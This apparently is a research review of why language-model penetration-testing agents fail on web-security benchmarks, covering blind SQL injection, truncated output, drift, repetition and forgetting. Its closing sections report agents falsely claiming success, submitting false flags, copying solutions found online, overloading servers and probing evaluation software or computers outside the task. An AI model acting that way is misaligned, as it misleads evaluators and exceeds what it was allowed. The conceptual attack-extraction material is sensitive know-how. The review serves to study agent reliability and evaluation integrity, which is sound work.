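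The preference for login forms predates language-model agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking User-oriented Pages*, counted where scanners sent their requests on a practice site. Black Widow, an academic scanner, sent 65.2% of its requests to the login section, and ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, sent 40.5%. A scanner that used Google's Gemini 1.0 to predict what a human visitor would do next sent only 2.0%. The result comes from a single site, and the researchers designed the Gemini scanner themselves, but it suggests that a language model can reduce this preference as well as show it.

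Focusing on login forms does not guarantee finding their flaws. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), researchers planted SQL injection flaws on two login pages of a test shop. The scanner ZAP found the flaw on the customer page but missed the one on the administrator page.

Recent scanners still miss parts of the applications they test. *SpiderSapien* (2026) describes a new scanner that found 32 confirmed cross-site scripting flaws in a set of test applications. Its competitors together found 29, but one of them found 24 of those in a single application. The competitors also reached thousands of lines of code that the new scanner missed.

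Searching incompletely, focusing too much on the login page and missing business-logic flaws are thus old problems in automated testing. The Zabbix error is different, because a conventional scanner runs preset tests and has no memory of products to mix up. Missing business-logic flaws is also more surprising in a language model than in a scanner, because GPT-5 could explain what a coupon is for and a scanner could not. Agents built on GPT-5 still kept looking for injections.

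## Why agents miss indirect signs of a hidden result

A site with a blind vulnerability never displays the result of an attack, so an agent can send data through the right input and still see nothing happen. It has to judge the attack by its side effects, which it may overlook, misread, or run out of steps while using. All three failures count the same, as an unsolved challenge.

### Pages, delays and outside contacts

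The easiest side effect to observe is a change in the page. *Formal Analysis of Vulnerabilities of Web Applications Based on SQL Injection* (De Meo, Rocchetto and Viganò, 2016) describes an attacker who makes a condition in the site's database command true or false and compares the responses. The responses may be entirely different pages, or they may differ only in a detail as small as the "Welcome back" greeting in the cookie challenge.

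If the page stays the same whatever the database finds, the attacker may still be able to learn the result from delayed responses. De Meo and colleagues note that a changed page is preferable in practice because waiting for delays is slower.

A third kind of sign is a request from the server to another computer. The flaw makes the server look up a name or fetch a file, for example, and the request is visible on that other computer but not in the site's response. An observer can see it only if they monitor such a computer and the server can reach it. The scaffold in *AWE* observed only the site's responses and their timing, so it would have missed this kind of sign. The studies of the XBOW challenges do not report separate results for such requests.

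### What it takes to notice a sign

An agent has to expect an indirect sign before it can notice one. If it assumes that success will appear as readable text, it searches for readable text. Bouchari and colleagues print part of a failed run in which the agent spent many of its last 15 steps searching the site's image files for words such as "flag". Such searches discard every line without the chosen word, so an agent that filtered a web page the same way would never see a greeting appear or disappear.

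The agent also has to know how the site normally behaves. An agent that has never seen the page with a greeting can't recognize a missing greeting as a sign, and a five-second reply is weak evidence if the site is often that slow. *ATOBench* (2026) tests how penetration-testing agents verify vulnerabilities when the target's evidence is misleading. Its rules let agents call a finding verified only if, where applicable, they have recorded the normal behavior or seen a clear difference.

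Agents sometimes attempt SQL injection without comparing any responses, which Ren and colleagues listed among the recurring failures in their tests. A comparison is uninformative if several things change at once, as happened in one of the unsuccessful cases that Fan and colleagues describe.

That case is another Kimi-K2.5 run, on a 2021 web challenge called no_pass_needed. The site checks a visitor's identity with a token, and the service that does the checking crashes when it receives certain malformed requests. The agent suspected the right kind of attack within its first four steps. Some of its scripts then failed because of bugs in its own code, and some of its requests crashed the service. The crashes were evidence that it was sending requests in a form the service couldn't handle, but after each failure the agent concluded that it had chosen the wrong trick.

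A later version found a form that crashed the service less often, but it kept switching back to the old form while also changing the contents of the token. When a request failed, either change could have been the cause.

In no_pass_needed the agent dismissed a useful signal as noise. The agent searching image files made the opposite mistake when it found the letters "nCTF" in one picture and followed them up as a possible piece of a flag. Image files contain long runs of arbitrary data, so a few suggestive letters can easily appear by chance.

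### Output that the model never receives

Sometimes the sign is in the site's response, but the scaffold removes it before the model can read it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured truncation in an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux system's activity. Over 720 runs, the scaffold cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, because they exceeded a fixed length.

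When the scaffold shortened a result, it always cut the end, so what the model saw depended on where it appeared in the result. Among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of cases and another in 4.7%. If a scaffold cut web pages the same way, a greeting near the bottom of a long page would be removed every time, and the replies to true and false conditions would look identical to the model.

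Losing output does not necessarily lead an agent to a wrong answer. In a controlled test, the Linux agent named the culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, although the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. Sehgal and colleagues then reversed the order of the data so that the cut removed the list naming the culprit. The agent still succeeded in all 15 runs, because the culprit also stood out in other tables, but the median rose to 76 calls. They also tried a larger record from a real system, in which the culprit was harder to spot by other means, and the agent was right in three of six runs without the cut and none of five with it. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but the larger record is closer to a blind vulnerability, which may produce only one sign.

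Scaffolds differ a lot in how much output they cut. *TurnCost* (2026) found only 518 shortened outputs among 56,164 in the records of coding agents, though they were spread over 367 of 600 runs. Agents narrowed their next request in 76.9% of cases when the scaffold's message included a suggestion for recovering the missing part, compared with 44.0% when it only marked the cut. Neither study involved attacks on websites, so we don't know how often shortening hides a sign from an attacking agent.

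It would also be hard to detect from trajectories. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the log of a run records what a tool delivered to the model, which may be less than the tool produced. A researcher reading the log could blame the model for overlooking a line it never received.

### How many answers a secret requires

An agent that notices the sign can use it as an oracle, but it still has to ask enough questions. Finding a random 20-character secret takes at least about 120 answers, and that many are enough only if each answer halves the remaining possibilities.

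Many questions are less informative than that. If the answer is yes with probability *p*, it carries on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 when *p* is one half, but only about 0.12 when *p* is 1/64, because the answer is then almost certain to be no.

Wrong answers further increase the number of questions needed. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, even an ideal question yields only 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises from 120 answers to about 226. Timing is especially prone to such errors because a busy server can be slow to answer for unrelated reasons. It also slows the attack. If each yes takes an extra five seconds and half the answers are yes, 120 questions add five minutes, half the time *AWE* allowed for a whole challenge.

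An agent that asks one yes-or-no question per step, and needs six to identify each character, could recover at most five characters of the secret in 30 steps and eight in 50. David and Gervais report an average of 25 tool calls per challenge, which is enough for four characters.

An agent can still complete a long extraction within these budgets, because a single step can run a program that sends many requests. Passwords that people choose are also usually less random than the one in this example, so finding them takes fewer answers. But an agent that sends only one request per step will probably run out of steps, however well it understands the oracle.

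### Noticing the oracle and finishing the job

Kimi-K2.5 failed in both ways on the cookie challenge. The original agent never noticed the oracle. The best of the next versions noticed it early but ran out of steps partway through the password, and mainly needed a faster way to use the oracle.

An agent can also confirm that a flaw works and still fail to retrieve the result. Yu and colleagues describe a run in which PentestAgent, using GPT-5.1, attacked Confluence, a program for shared documents. The agent showed that it could read files on the server. It then ran a command that counted the lines in a file and saved the number on the server. When it tried to read the number back through the same flaw, the site returned an ordinary preview page and the agent couldn't extract the number.

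Yu and colleagues found this pattern of partial success without the required evidence in 7.9% of the failed runs, or about 23 of 291. The percentages for PentestAgent correspond to six such runs each with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, so the stronger GPT-5.1 had just as many, even though it solved more tasks overall.

More runs may have failed for lack of readable output than the researchers counted, because their most common label, failure to construct a working attack, also covers attacks with no workable way of returning the result. They do not say how many runs that applies to. Neither they nor the other researchers count the runs in which an agent received an indirect sign and overlooked it.

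### Scores from three challenges

Most of the evidence on blind SQL injection comes from very few tasks. *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) reports that only three of the 104 XBOW challenges carry that label. Narisetty and Kore work for LaunchSafe, which sells an automated security testing product built on the Mako agent system.

| Study | Model | Blind SQL injection challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
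| David and Gervais | GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| *AWE* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bouchari and colleagues | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0 by either model |
| Narisetty and Kore | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro for runs that stalled | 3 | 3 |

All four studies drew on the XBOW collection, so the table almost certainly describes the same three challenges several times over.

With only three challenges, each one changes a score by 33 percentage points. If the scaffolds in the first two rows were equally good and chance decided which two of their six attempts succeeded, the same scaffold would get both successes 40% of the time. An agent that solves 60% of such challenges would still fail all three about 6% of the time.

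*AWE* credits David and Gervais's scaffold, MAPTA, with solving one of the three blind challenges, but David and Gervais report that it solved none. The two papers' counts of solved challenges for ordinary SQL injection also differ by one. *AWE* took its figures for MAPTA from the published results for each challenge and does not explain the discrepancies.

David and Gervais attribute the failures to weakness in detecting timing signs and in refining the attack. The agent may have missed the oracle, or found it but been unable to use it well. They do not distinguish between these two problems or describe the three runs, so their result shows that GPT-5 failed in their scaffold but not at which point.

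Bouchari and colleagues discuss their only blind SQL injection challenge, which the benchmark rates as easy, together with three command injection challenges. They do not say whether the command injection challenges were also blind.

### Did the context window fill up?

Bouchari and colleagues attribute these four failures to long exchanges that take up so much of the context window that the agent's reasoning deteriorates. That explanation applies only if the agent had already recognized the flaw and begun to exploit it.

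Their own counts suggest that this seldom happened. All but one of the failures after recognition involved cross-site scripting, so at least three of the four injection challenges probably failed before recognition. If the one exception was the race condition, then all four injection challenges probably failed before recognition.

Bouchari and colleagues write that none of the agents could recognize the flaws the planner missed or form a plan for them, and that such a failure immediately rules out any attempt at exploitation. So another part of the agent did not correct the planner's pre-attack diagnosis later and then fail during a long extraction.

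The size of GPT-5's context window is a second reason for doubt. It holds about 400,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. An agent would have to add an average of 8,000 tokens per step, without ever summarizing, to fill it in 50 steps.

David and Gervais publish far lower totals for the same model. MAPTA processed about 53.8 million input tokens for 2,613 commands, or roughly 20,600 per command, about 5% of the window. In the Codex runs by Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5 used around 36,000 tokens per tool call. Both figures are averages over all challenges, and the blind challenges may have produced much longer exchanges. A model may also reason less well long before its window is full. Still, nobody has published a measurement showing a nearly full window in a failed blind attack.

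An agent can also lose information when its context window is almost empty. In the 720 runs that Sehgal and colleagues studied, the largest prompt took up only 5.75% of the window, yet the scaffold had cut a third of the tool results. A researcher who saw that agent forget or miss something could easily have blamed a full window.

Other results suggest that command injection is unlikely to be a lasting barrier for agents. *AWE* reports that MAPTA with GPT-5 solved nine of the 11 XBOW challenges labeled command injection. If the three that defeated Bouchari and colleagues' agents are among those 11, MAPTA must have solved at least one of them with the same model. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved all 11 on both passes without any special memory system.

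GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens than GPT-5 over the two passes (102.9 million against 183.7 million), and its shorter exchanges may have helped. Exchange length could therefore still matter for agents that recognize the flaw and start extracting data, but it does not explain most of the failures that Bouchari and colleagues observed.

Their explanation for the three cross-site scripting failures, the lack of a browser, has some support. The scaffold in *AWE* had a browser and solved 20 of the 23 cross-site scripting challenges, compared with MAPTA's 13. But the lack of a browser cannot fully explain the failures, because GPT-5 averaged 71.7% on the same 23 challenges in Codex, which Dhakal and colleagues list as having no browser verification.

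### Agents that noticed and finished

GPT-4 had already carried out a blind SQL injection in early 2024, at least when it had documents on the subject. *AWE* adds trials on a standard practice site with a flaw that can be detected only through delays. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 70% of them, GPT-4o in 60% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55%. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper reports ten trials for each type of flaw, which cannot produce 55%. With so few trials, the ranking of the models is also uncertain. Still, even models from 2024 and early 2025 could evidently use a timing sign when their scaffold had a routine for that kind of flaw.

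Narisetty and Kore report that Mako solved all 104 XBOW challenges, including the three blind ones. They planted new random flags and counted only those that appeared in the target's real responses. They also list a competing system, KinoSec, as solving 103, so it must have solved at least two of the blind ones.

Mako's result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar sites. LaunchSafe built or improved about 50 of its tools during the campaign in response to failures on these same challenges, and it could use the challenges' source code in development between runs. By the final runs, the system had tools designed for the kinds of flaw it would face.

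Most of the other successes also involved preparation. GPT-4 had its documents, the scaffold in *AWE* had its routines, and Kimi-K2.5 had a scaffold revised after its earlier failures. Each gave the agent a direct or indirect cue that a hidden result might be detectable in some other way. This suggests that agents often fail because they don't expect indirect signs, but it doesn't prove it, because the preparation may also have made the extraction itself faster or more reliable.

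A plain agent without such preparation would be a better test, and the runs by Dhakal and colleagues come close to that. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 99 of the 104 challenges at least once in two passes. But the breakdown of results does not list blind SQL injection separately, so the five unsolved challenges could include all three blind ones.

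## Why agents stay on a failing path or leave a working one

An agent that starts with a wrong idea about a website can still succeed if it gives the idea up in time. But a failed request doesn't always mean the idea is wrong. The flaw may be on another page or of another kind, or the agent may have found the right flaw and made a mistake in the request. An agent that concludes it made such a mistake changes a detail and tries again.

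How far a failure should shake the agent's confidence depends on how often a correct idea fails anyway. Suppose an agent gives its idea a 60% chance of being right, and a correct idea works on 30% of attempts. After *n* failures, the chance that the idea is right has fallen to

0.6 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.4)

This chance is 51% after one failure, 34% after three and 20% after five. The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If the agent makes the same mistake in all five requests, the last four failures add almost no information and the chance stays near 51%. An agent that repeats itself therefore uses steps without learning whether to move on.

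Earlier attempts also stay in the agent's notes, so after a long series of failures on one page, most of what the model reads is about that page. *MazeRunner*, published in August 2026, calls this a "depth-first trap" and argues that the accumulated failures keep the model focused on the attack that produced them. The paper gives examples from its logs but doesn't test this explanation by varying the number of recorded failures.

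### Committing too early

Deng and colleagues describe a run by PentestGPT on Falafel, a deliberately vulnerable machine from the training platform Hack The Box. The agent completed the first step, a blind SQL injection, and extracted password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. It then tried to recover the administrator's password by hashing lists of likely passwords and looking for a match, and failed 47 times. The form of the hash was a clue to another way in that did not require the password, but the agent never considered it. The paper does not say which model produced the run, but PentestGPT was tested on such machines with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

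Across 13 machines, PentestGPT explored an average of 3.2 approaches and took 12.4 steps on one before switching. PentestGPT v2, a successor by Deng and colleagues, explored 7.8 approaches and switched after 5.1 steps. At those rates, a 30-step run would cover about two approaches with PentestGPT and nearly six with PentestGPT v2.

Agents can also fail by leaving the right path too early. PlayerTwo was the only one of the 13 machines that PentestGPT v2 never broke into. The attack there goes through an unusual game service with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service but abandoned it after failing three times to find a way in.

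An agent may also commit to an attack because it is common. On Garfield, a Windows target, the system tested in *MazeRunner* tried several well-known attacks but never the unusual one that the target required. The paper attributes this to the models' statistical preference for methods they have seen often. This is consistent with the idea that training text shapes where agents look, but the paper did not examine any training text.

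### Drifting to side tasks

Yu and colleagues use the term path drift for runs in which the agent loses focus on the attack and works on irrelevant or unpromising tasks. They found it in 163 of 291 failed runs (56.0%). In one of them, several requests sent by EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 timed out. The agent then started checking its connection and guessing which protocol the server used, and never returned to the flaw.

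The published percentages imply that EnIGMA drifted in 85 of its 95 failed runs, while the other two systems together drifted in 78 of 196. The choice of model made much less difference, with agents drifting in 57% of failed runs with GPT-4.1 and 55% with GPT-5.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that EnIGMA's interactive tools make it more likely to keep repairing an attack on the wrong part of the site.

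Bouchari and colleagues call a similar habit "scholar-like enumeration", in which the agent works through one plausible but irrelevant possibility after another. They print excerpts from two runs, which probably used GPT-5 because the excerpts illustrate a comparison done with that model.

In the first run, the agent confirmed at step 9 that the site would show any customer's receipt to anyone who supplied the order number. It could have started looking through the receipts then, but it first guessed at addresses and tried an unrelated attack. It then went back to the receipts and found the flag at step 22. The detour took six of the 50 steps allowed, and a careful human tester might have made the same quick checks in case one offered an easier way in.

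In the second run, the agent had confirmed by step 31 that it could bypass a filter meant to block cross-site scripting. It never used the bypass, and it spent most of its last 15 steps on the search through image files described earlier.

Bouchari and colleagues treat this as a lead the agent should have followed. But the agent had no browser, so it may have turned to the images partly because it could not finish the attack.

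### Repeating what has already failed

Yu and colleagues found that in two thirds of failed runs, the agent repeated an action, assumption or strategy that had already failed in the same run. For example, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 tried to edit a script while working on Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014. The scaffold returned a message that the edit had failed, with an instruction not to repeat it, but the agent attempted the same edit again later in the run.

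The link between drift and repeated mistakes looks weaker than Yu and colleagues suggest when they call it particularly strong. They report repeated mistakes in 122 of the 163 runs that drifted (74.8%), but their figures also show them in 72 of the 128 failed runs that did not drift (56%). Part of that gap arises because EnIGMA often both drifted and repeated mistakes. If the two were unrelated within each of the six combinations of system and model, about 114 runs would still show both by chance, only eight fewer than the 122 observed.

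A stronger model did not reliably reduce repetition. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes fell from 75.9% to 39.0% for PentestAgent but rose from 51.8% to 82.2% for PentestGPT. Yu and colleagues do not explain the rise.

They also found that 35.7% of the failed runs repeated a mistake from an earlier run on the same target. On a flaw in Drupal, a program for building websites, EnIGMA with GPT-5.1 attacked the registration page in both its second and third runs, which Yu and colleagues consider the wrong place. They regard this as a weakness of memory, but the runs were independent, so the agent presumably had no record of its earlier attempt. A better explanation is that the model makes the same first guess each time. That would also help explain why additional attempts solve fewer new challenges than expected from chance alone.

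*MazeRunner* measures wasted effort by counting invalid commands. It compares three systems, each running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on ten Hack The Box targets released between February and April 2026. Across all targets, the counts add up to 13,139 commands, and the paper classifies 4,382 of them, a third, as invalid. PentestGPT v2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the worst runs, with 281 invalid commands out of 390 on a target called Pirate. Invalid commands include repetitions and contradictions but also ordinary tool errors, so repeated commands make up less than a third of the total.

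### Forgetting clues

An agent may also lose information it has found and still needs. Deng and colleagues attributed 18% of the 200 failures they studied to forgetting. Typically, the agent found login details while exploring but no longer had them when it began the attack, so it had to search for them again or failed to log in. In *MazeRunner*, ten of the 56 runs that did not gain full control of the target (also 18%) involved forgotten clues.

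The problem appears well beyond these two studies. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review, by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 experimental studies. The researchers found that agents often lose track of credentials, sessions and network routes when an attack moves from one stage to the next. Sometimes the agent still has the information, but it is out of date or linked to the wrong computer or account. The researchers blame this kind of outdated picture of the network for most failures to move from one computer to another.

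Not every system has this problem. Markovic reports that Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 multi-computer test environments, while the strongest competing system did so in three. Agents have more to remember when attacking a whole network than a single website, so forgetting may matter less in web challenges than the review suggests.

Deng and colleagues tested whether a fuller context window makes forgetting worse. They wrote 50 penetration-testing instructions with unambiguous correct answers and placed different amounts of realistic tool output before each one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the instructions correctly more than 90% of the time until the text filled 40% of the window. Accuracy fell to 78% when the window was 60% full and to 61% when it was 80% full. Once the window was more than 40% full, 42% of the errors came from ignoring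 relevant information earlier in the text.

These models date from 2024, and their context windows ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens, so the same percentage meant very different amounts of text. Newer models may cope better. The experiment supports the idea that long runs cause forgetting, but only for runs that fill a large part of the window. David and Gervais's figures for GPT-5 imply that its runs filled about 5% of the window on average.

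Trajectories also don't always show whether an agent forgot something or ignored it. When EnIGMA repeated its failed edit, the warning may or may not still have been in its notes.

### How far the classifications agree

In February 2026, Deng and colleagues attributed 42% of 200 agent failures to a lack of capability, which covers missing tools, incorrect commands, misread output and gaps in knowledge. They attributed the other 58% to poor planning and memory.

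The overall split of failures is a poor guide to attacks on websites. Missing capability caused most failures on the XBOW web challenges, which typically take one to three steps. On a simulated company network of five computers, where an attack takes five to ten steps, problems with planning and memory caused 79% of failures.

The three studies that counted causes used different categories. The figures for *MazeRunner* below combine its three systems.

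| Problem | Yu and colleagues (291 failed runs) | Deng and colleagues (200) | *MazeRunner* (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or premature choice of attack | 42.6% | 16% | 51.8% |
| Drift to side tasks | 56.0% | no category | no category |
| Repeated mistakes within a run | 66.7% | no category | no category |
| Forgotten clues | no category | 18% | 17.9% |
| Exploring without acting | no category | 12% | no category |
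| Failure to connect the stages of an attack | no category | 12% | no category |
| Abandoning a workable attack | no category | no category | 21.4% |
| Trouble carrying out the attack | 80.8% | 42% | 37.5% |

Deng and colleagues apparently gave each run a single cause, since their percentages add up to 100. The other two studies allowed several causes per run, which raises their figures, so the matching 18% for forgetting is partly a coincidence. The same behavior can also be classified differently from study to study. Deng and colleagues count the 47 failed attempts to recover a password as premature commitment, but Yu and colleagues would probably have also labelled them as repeated mistakes.

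The two studies also tested mostly different systems. Yu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both tested PentestGPT, but the PentestAgent in one study is a different program from the PentestAgent in the other.

Despite these differences, all three studies found that agents often make mistakes in choosing or managing an attack and often have trouble carrying one out. Neither problem accounts for nearly all the failures, and the studies do not agree closely enough to establish which is more common.

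Only Yu and colleagues published a measure of how consistently people applied the labels. Their score for the trial set of 60 runs is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the annotators agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. For drift, they agreed on 92% of the runs and would have agreed on about 53% by chance, for a kappa of 0.83. The kappa was 0.70 for repetition within a run and 0.77 for repetition between runs.

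These scores may overstate agreement somewhat, because the researchers developed the categories from the same 60 runs and compared the two annotators' labels only after converting them to the final categories. Across all 291 failures, the average kappa for the nine causes was 0.65, compared with 0.71 in the trial. The labels are reliable enough to show that drift and repetition were common, but small differences between systems may not be meaningful.

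In the study by Deng and colleagues, two researchers coded the runs independently and resolved disagreements by discussion, but the paper reports no agreement score. *MazeRunner* reports neither an agreement score nor the number of people who did the coding. Its researchers were also judging their own system against two competitors. They found forgotten clues in one of their system's 17 failed runs and in nine of the competitors' 39.

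For all three, annotators who know the solution can easily call an attack premature or irrelevant when it was a reasonable choice given what the agent had seen.

### What planning components changed

Bouchari and colleagues gave GPT-5 a separate planner and a component that checked each action. The average run fell from 31.6 steps to 24.1, and its cost fell from 90 cents to 59. But the average time rose from under six minutes to more than 15, because the additional components ran on every challenge.

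The planner saved steps mostly in failed runs. Successful runs took about 11 steps on average with or without it. Failed runs used nearly all of the 50 available steps without the planner and stopped after around 40 with it. The planner also made the agent more consistent. The agent solved 16 challenges on all three attempts, up from 12, but did not solve more challenges overall. Bouchari and colleagues say that the planner fixed the scholar-like enumeration, but they did not count how many runs showed it.

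Deng and colleagues added components to a GPT-5.2 agent one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. The basic agent solved 54% of the XBOW challenges. Its score rose to 68% with better tools, 77% with a planner that estimated how difficult each approach was, and 85% with a separate memory. On the five-computer network, better tools made no difference, while the planner and the memory each let the agent take over one more computer. The planner was tested only with the better tools already added, so these figures do not show what it would have achieved alone.

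The complete system failed nine XBOW challenges with Claude Opus 4.5. Deng and colleagues describe four of these as blind injections that required a long, timing-based extraction of data, and the other five as multi-stage attacks. So even an agent with a planner and a memory had trouble with blind vulnerabilities.

*MazeRunner* removed components instead. Its full system, running on GPT-5.2, completed 73.5% of the subtasks on five targets. Without its separate store of tasks and clues it completed 58.8%, and without the component that reviewed failures it completed 51.5% and used over 80% more tokens. The researchers chose the five targets because the full system had already got into them, which favors the full system, since some of its earlier successes may have been lucky.

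The paper also retested PentestGPT v2 on its ten newer targets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PentestGPT v2 completed 54 of 149 subtasks, while Claude Code, without the additional planning system, completed 51, a much smaller gap than in the original results. *MazeRunner* argues that PentestGPT v2 had found published solutions on the web during its original tests. Deng and colleagues say they kept such solutions out of the system's knowledge base, but that would not stop an agent from finding them online. The models and targets also differed between the two tests, and each system apparently attempted each new target only once with each model.

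At least for short web challenges, later results cast doubt on Deng and colleagues' conclusion that better models cannot replace this kind of planning. On the XBOW challenges, GPT-5.5 in the general-purpose Codex scaffold did about as well as the best result from their system. *MazeRunner* also reports that Kimi K3, a newer model than those in its main tests, can sometimes manage without elaborate external planning. However, the paper gives no success rate and says that the number of tokens and commands varies widely.

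## How agents report successes they have not achieved

Agents sometimes mistake an error page, a slightly different reply or a guess for proof that an attack succeeded. This is the opposite of missing an oracle, where the agent reads too little into a website's response. In both cases, the agent has not worked out how the site would have responded if the attack had failed.

Yu and colleagues describe a run in which PentestGPT, using GPT-5.1, attacked WebLogic, a program that runs business applications on a server. The task was to run a command on the server and retrieve its output. The server replied with an error that contained no output and showed only that something had gone wrong while handling the request, but PentestGPT went on as if the command had run. In the no_pass_needed challenge, by contrast, Kimi-K2.5 dismissed crashes it could have learned from.

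### Claims that failed the audit

The agents reported success in 132 of the 360 runs (36.7%), but Yu and colleagues confirmed only 69 of these successes (19.2% of all runs). They rejected the other 63, nearly half of the claims. A run counted as a success only if the agent exploited the flaw named in the task to obtain the required evidence, such as the contents of a certain file. Claims based on odd responses, guesses or a route unrelated to that flaw did not count.

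An agent that reads the right file through an unrelated flaw has still broken in, so its claim of success may not be false in the ordinary sense. CVE-Bench would probably have counted a similar result as a success. Yu and colleagues do not say how many of the 63 claims were like this, and they acknowledge that their criteria may exclude some results that would be acceptable in practice. Their audit is therefore better evidence of how often agents did what the task required than of how often they broke in.

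How much a claim is worth also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The figures imply that agents reported all 69 valid successes and also reported success in 63 of the 291 failed runs, or 21.6%. If an agent succeeds in a share *s* of its runs and falsely reports success at that rate in the rest, the share of its claims that are true is

*s* / (*s* + 0.216 × (1 − *s*))

This gives 52% for the audit, where *s* was 0.192. The figure would be 87% for an agent that succeeded in 60% of its runs and 20% for one that succeeded in 5%. Claims of success would therefore be least reliable on hard targets, unless agents were more cautious about making them there.

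The best models are now far stronger than the two in the audit. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range, or simulated network, that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. By the formula, a higher success rate would make a model's claims of success more reliable, even if it misread its failures as often as the audited models did.

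Agents misjudged evidence more often than they made false claims. Yu and colleagues found mistaken verification in 145 of the failed runs (49.8%), meaning that the agent applied the wrong test for success or accepted weak evidence. At least 82 of those runs did not end in a false claim, perhaps because the agent misjudged only an intermediate step or discovered the mistake later.

| System | Failed runs with mistaken verification, GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
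|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| PentestAgent | 48.1% | 41.5% |
| EnIGMA | 80.9% | 89.6% |

With GPT-5.1, the rates correspond to three of PentestGPT's 45 failed runs and 43 of EnIGMA's 48. Both agents used the same model, so the scaffold must have caused much of the difference. EnIGMA was designed for challenges that end with a recognizable flag, whereas these tasks often required less distinctive evidence, such as the output of a command. That mismatch may have contributed to the difference, but the audit did not test this.

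Only 11 runs failed mainly at the stage of checking the result. In most of the others, the attack ran into trouble earlier. Better judgment of results would probably have made the agents' reports more accurate without producing many more break-ins.

### False flags

Agents sometimes mistake other text for a flag. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues tested 13 open-source scaffolds and two general coding agents on a selection of the XBOW challenges, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. On one challenge, the home page contained an encoded string that decoded to a joke in curly brackets, the usual format of a flag. At least three scaffolds submitted the joke as the flag.

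In another run, an agent sent the site a test phrase, saw the phrase appear on the page and mistook it for the flag. It had already worked out how to combine the site's two flaws, so it might have found the real flag if it had not made this mistake.

False reports of success sometimes come from the scaffold rather than the model. Some scaffolds scan the model's text for anything that looks like a flag and end the run when they find it. In one case, the scaffold stopped at a placeholder that the model had written but had never treated as the flag.

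Peng and colleagues list 28 cases of false flags across six scaffolds, although they count eight scaffolds in their summary. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also each submitted a false flag on the challenge with the joke. Stronger models can therefore make this mistake too, but one case from each is too few to show how often they do.

False flags inflate a success count based on the agents' own reports. If the evaluator instead compares each answer with the planted flag, the agent gets no credit for a false one. The score can then understate what the agent could have done, because it may have ended the run before using all its steps.

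An ordinary penetration test has no planted flag to confirm success, so a mistaken result can go straight into the report. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human testers working with language models, describes a report that said login details had come from one computer when the evidence showed they had come from another. When another tester could not reproduce a reported result, the model corrected its instructions and revised the report, and the tester accepted the new version. Some reports also left out genuine findings from earlier in the test.

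### Correct answers obtained the wrong way

An agent can submit the correct flag without breaking into anything. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how this happened in tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

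Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where the agent gains access to the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI found that GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution it had found online three times and o3 did so once, together making up 0.3% of runs. On CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, agents caused the required damage without using the intended flaw in 4.8% of runs, for example by overloading a server until it stopped responding. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4 were among the models that did this. Both percentages are lower bounds because the review may have missed cases.

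Using a published solution makes an agent look better at attacking unfamiliar sites than it is, since those have no published walkthroughs. Overloading a server makes an agent look better at exploiting a particular flaw than it is, but the site still goes down, so the result is reasonable evidence of one kind of harm. Cheating can also distort comparisons between models because, as CAISI's *Background* points out, a loophole in effect penalizes models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

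Flaws in a benchmark can have a much larger effect than these percentages suggest. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a checklist for assessing whether a task requires the skill it is supposed to test and whether a passing score means success. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

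Newer models also try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's figures for five models in cyber tests. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. The models searched for solutions online, attacked computers outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers.

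These are rates of attempted cheating, so they do not show how much it inflated the scores. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI staff read the transcripts behind all published capability results and know of no successful cheating remaining in them. But it also reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another testing organization.

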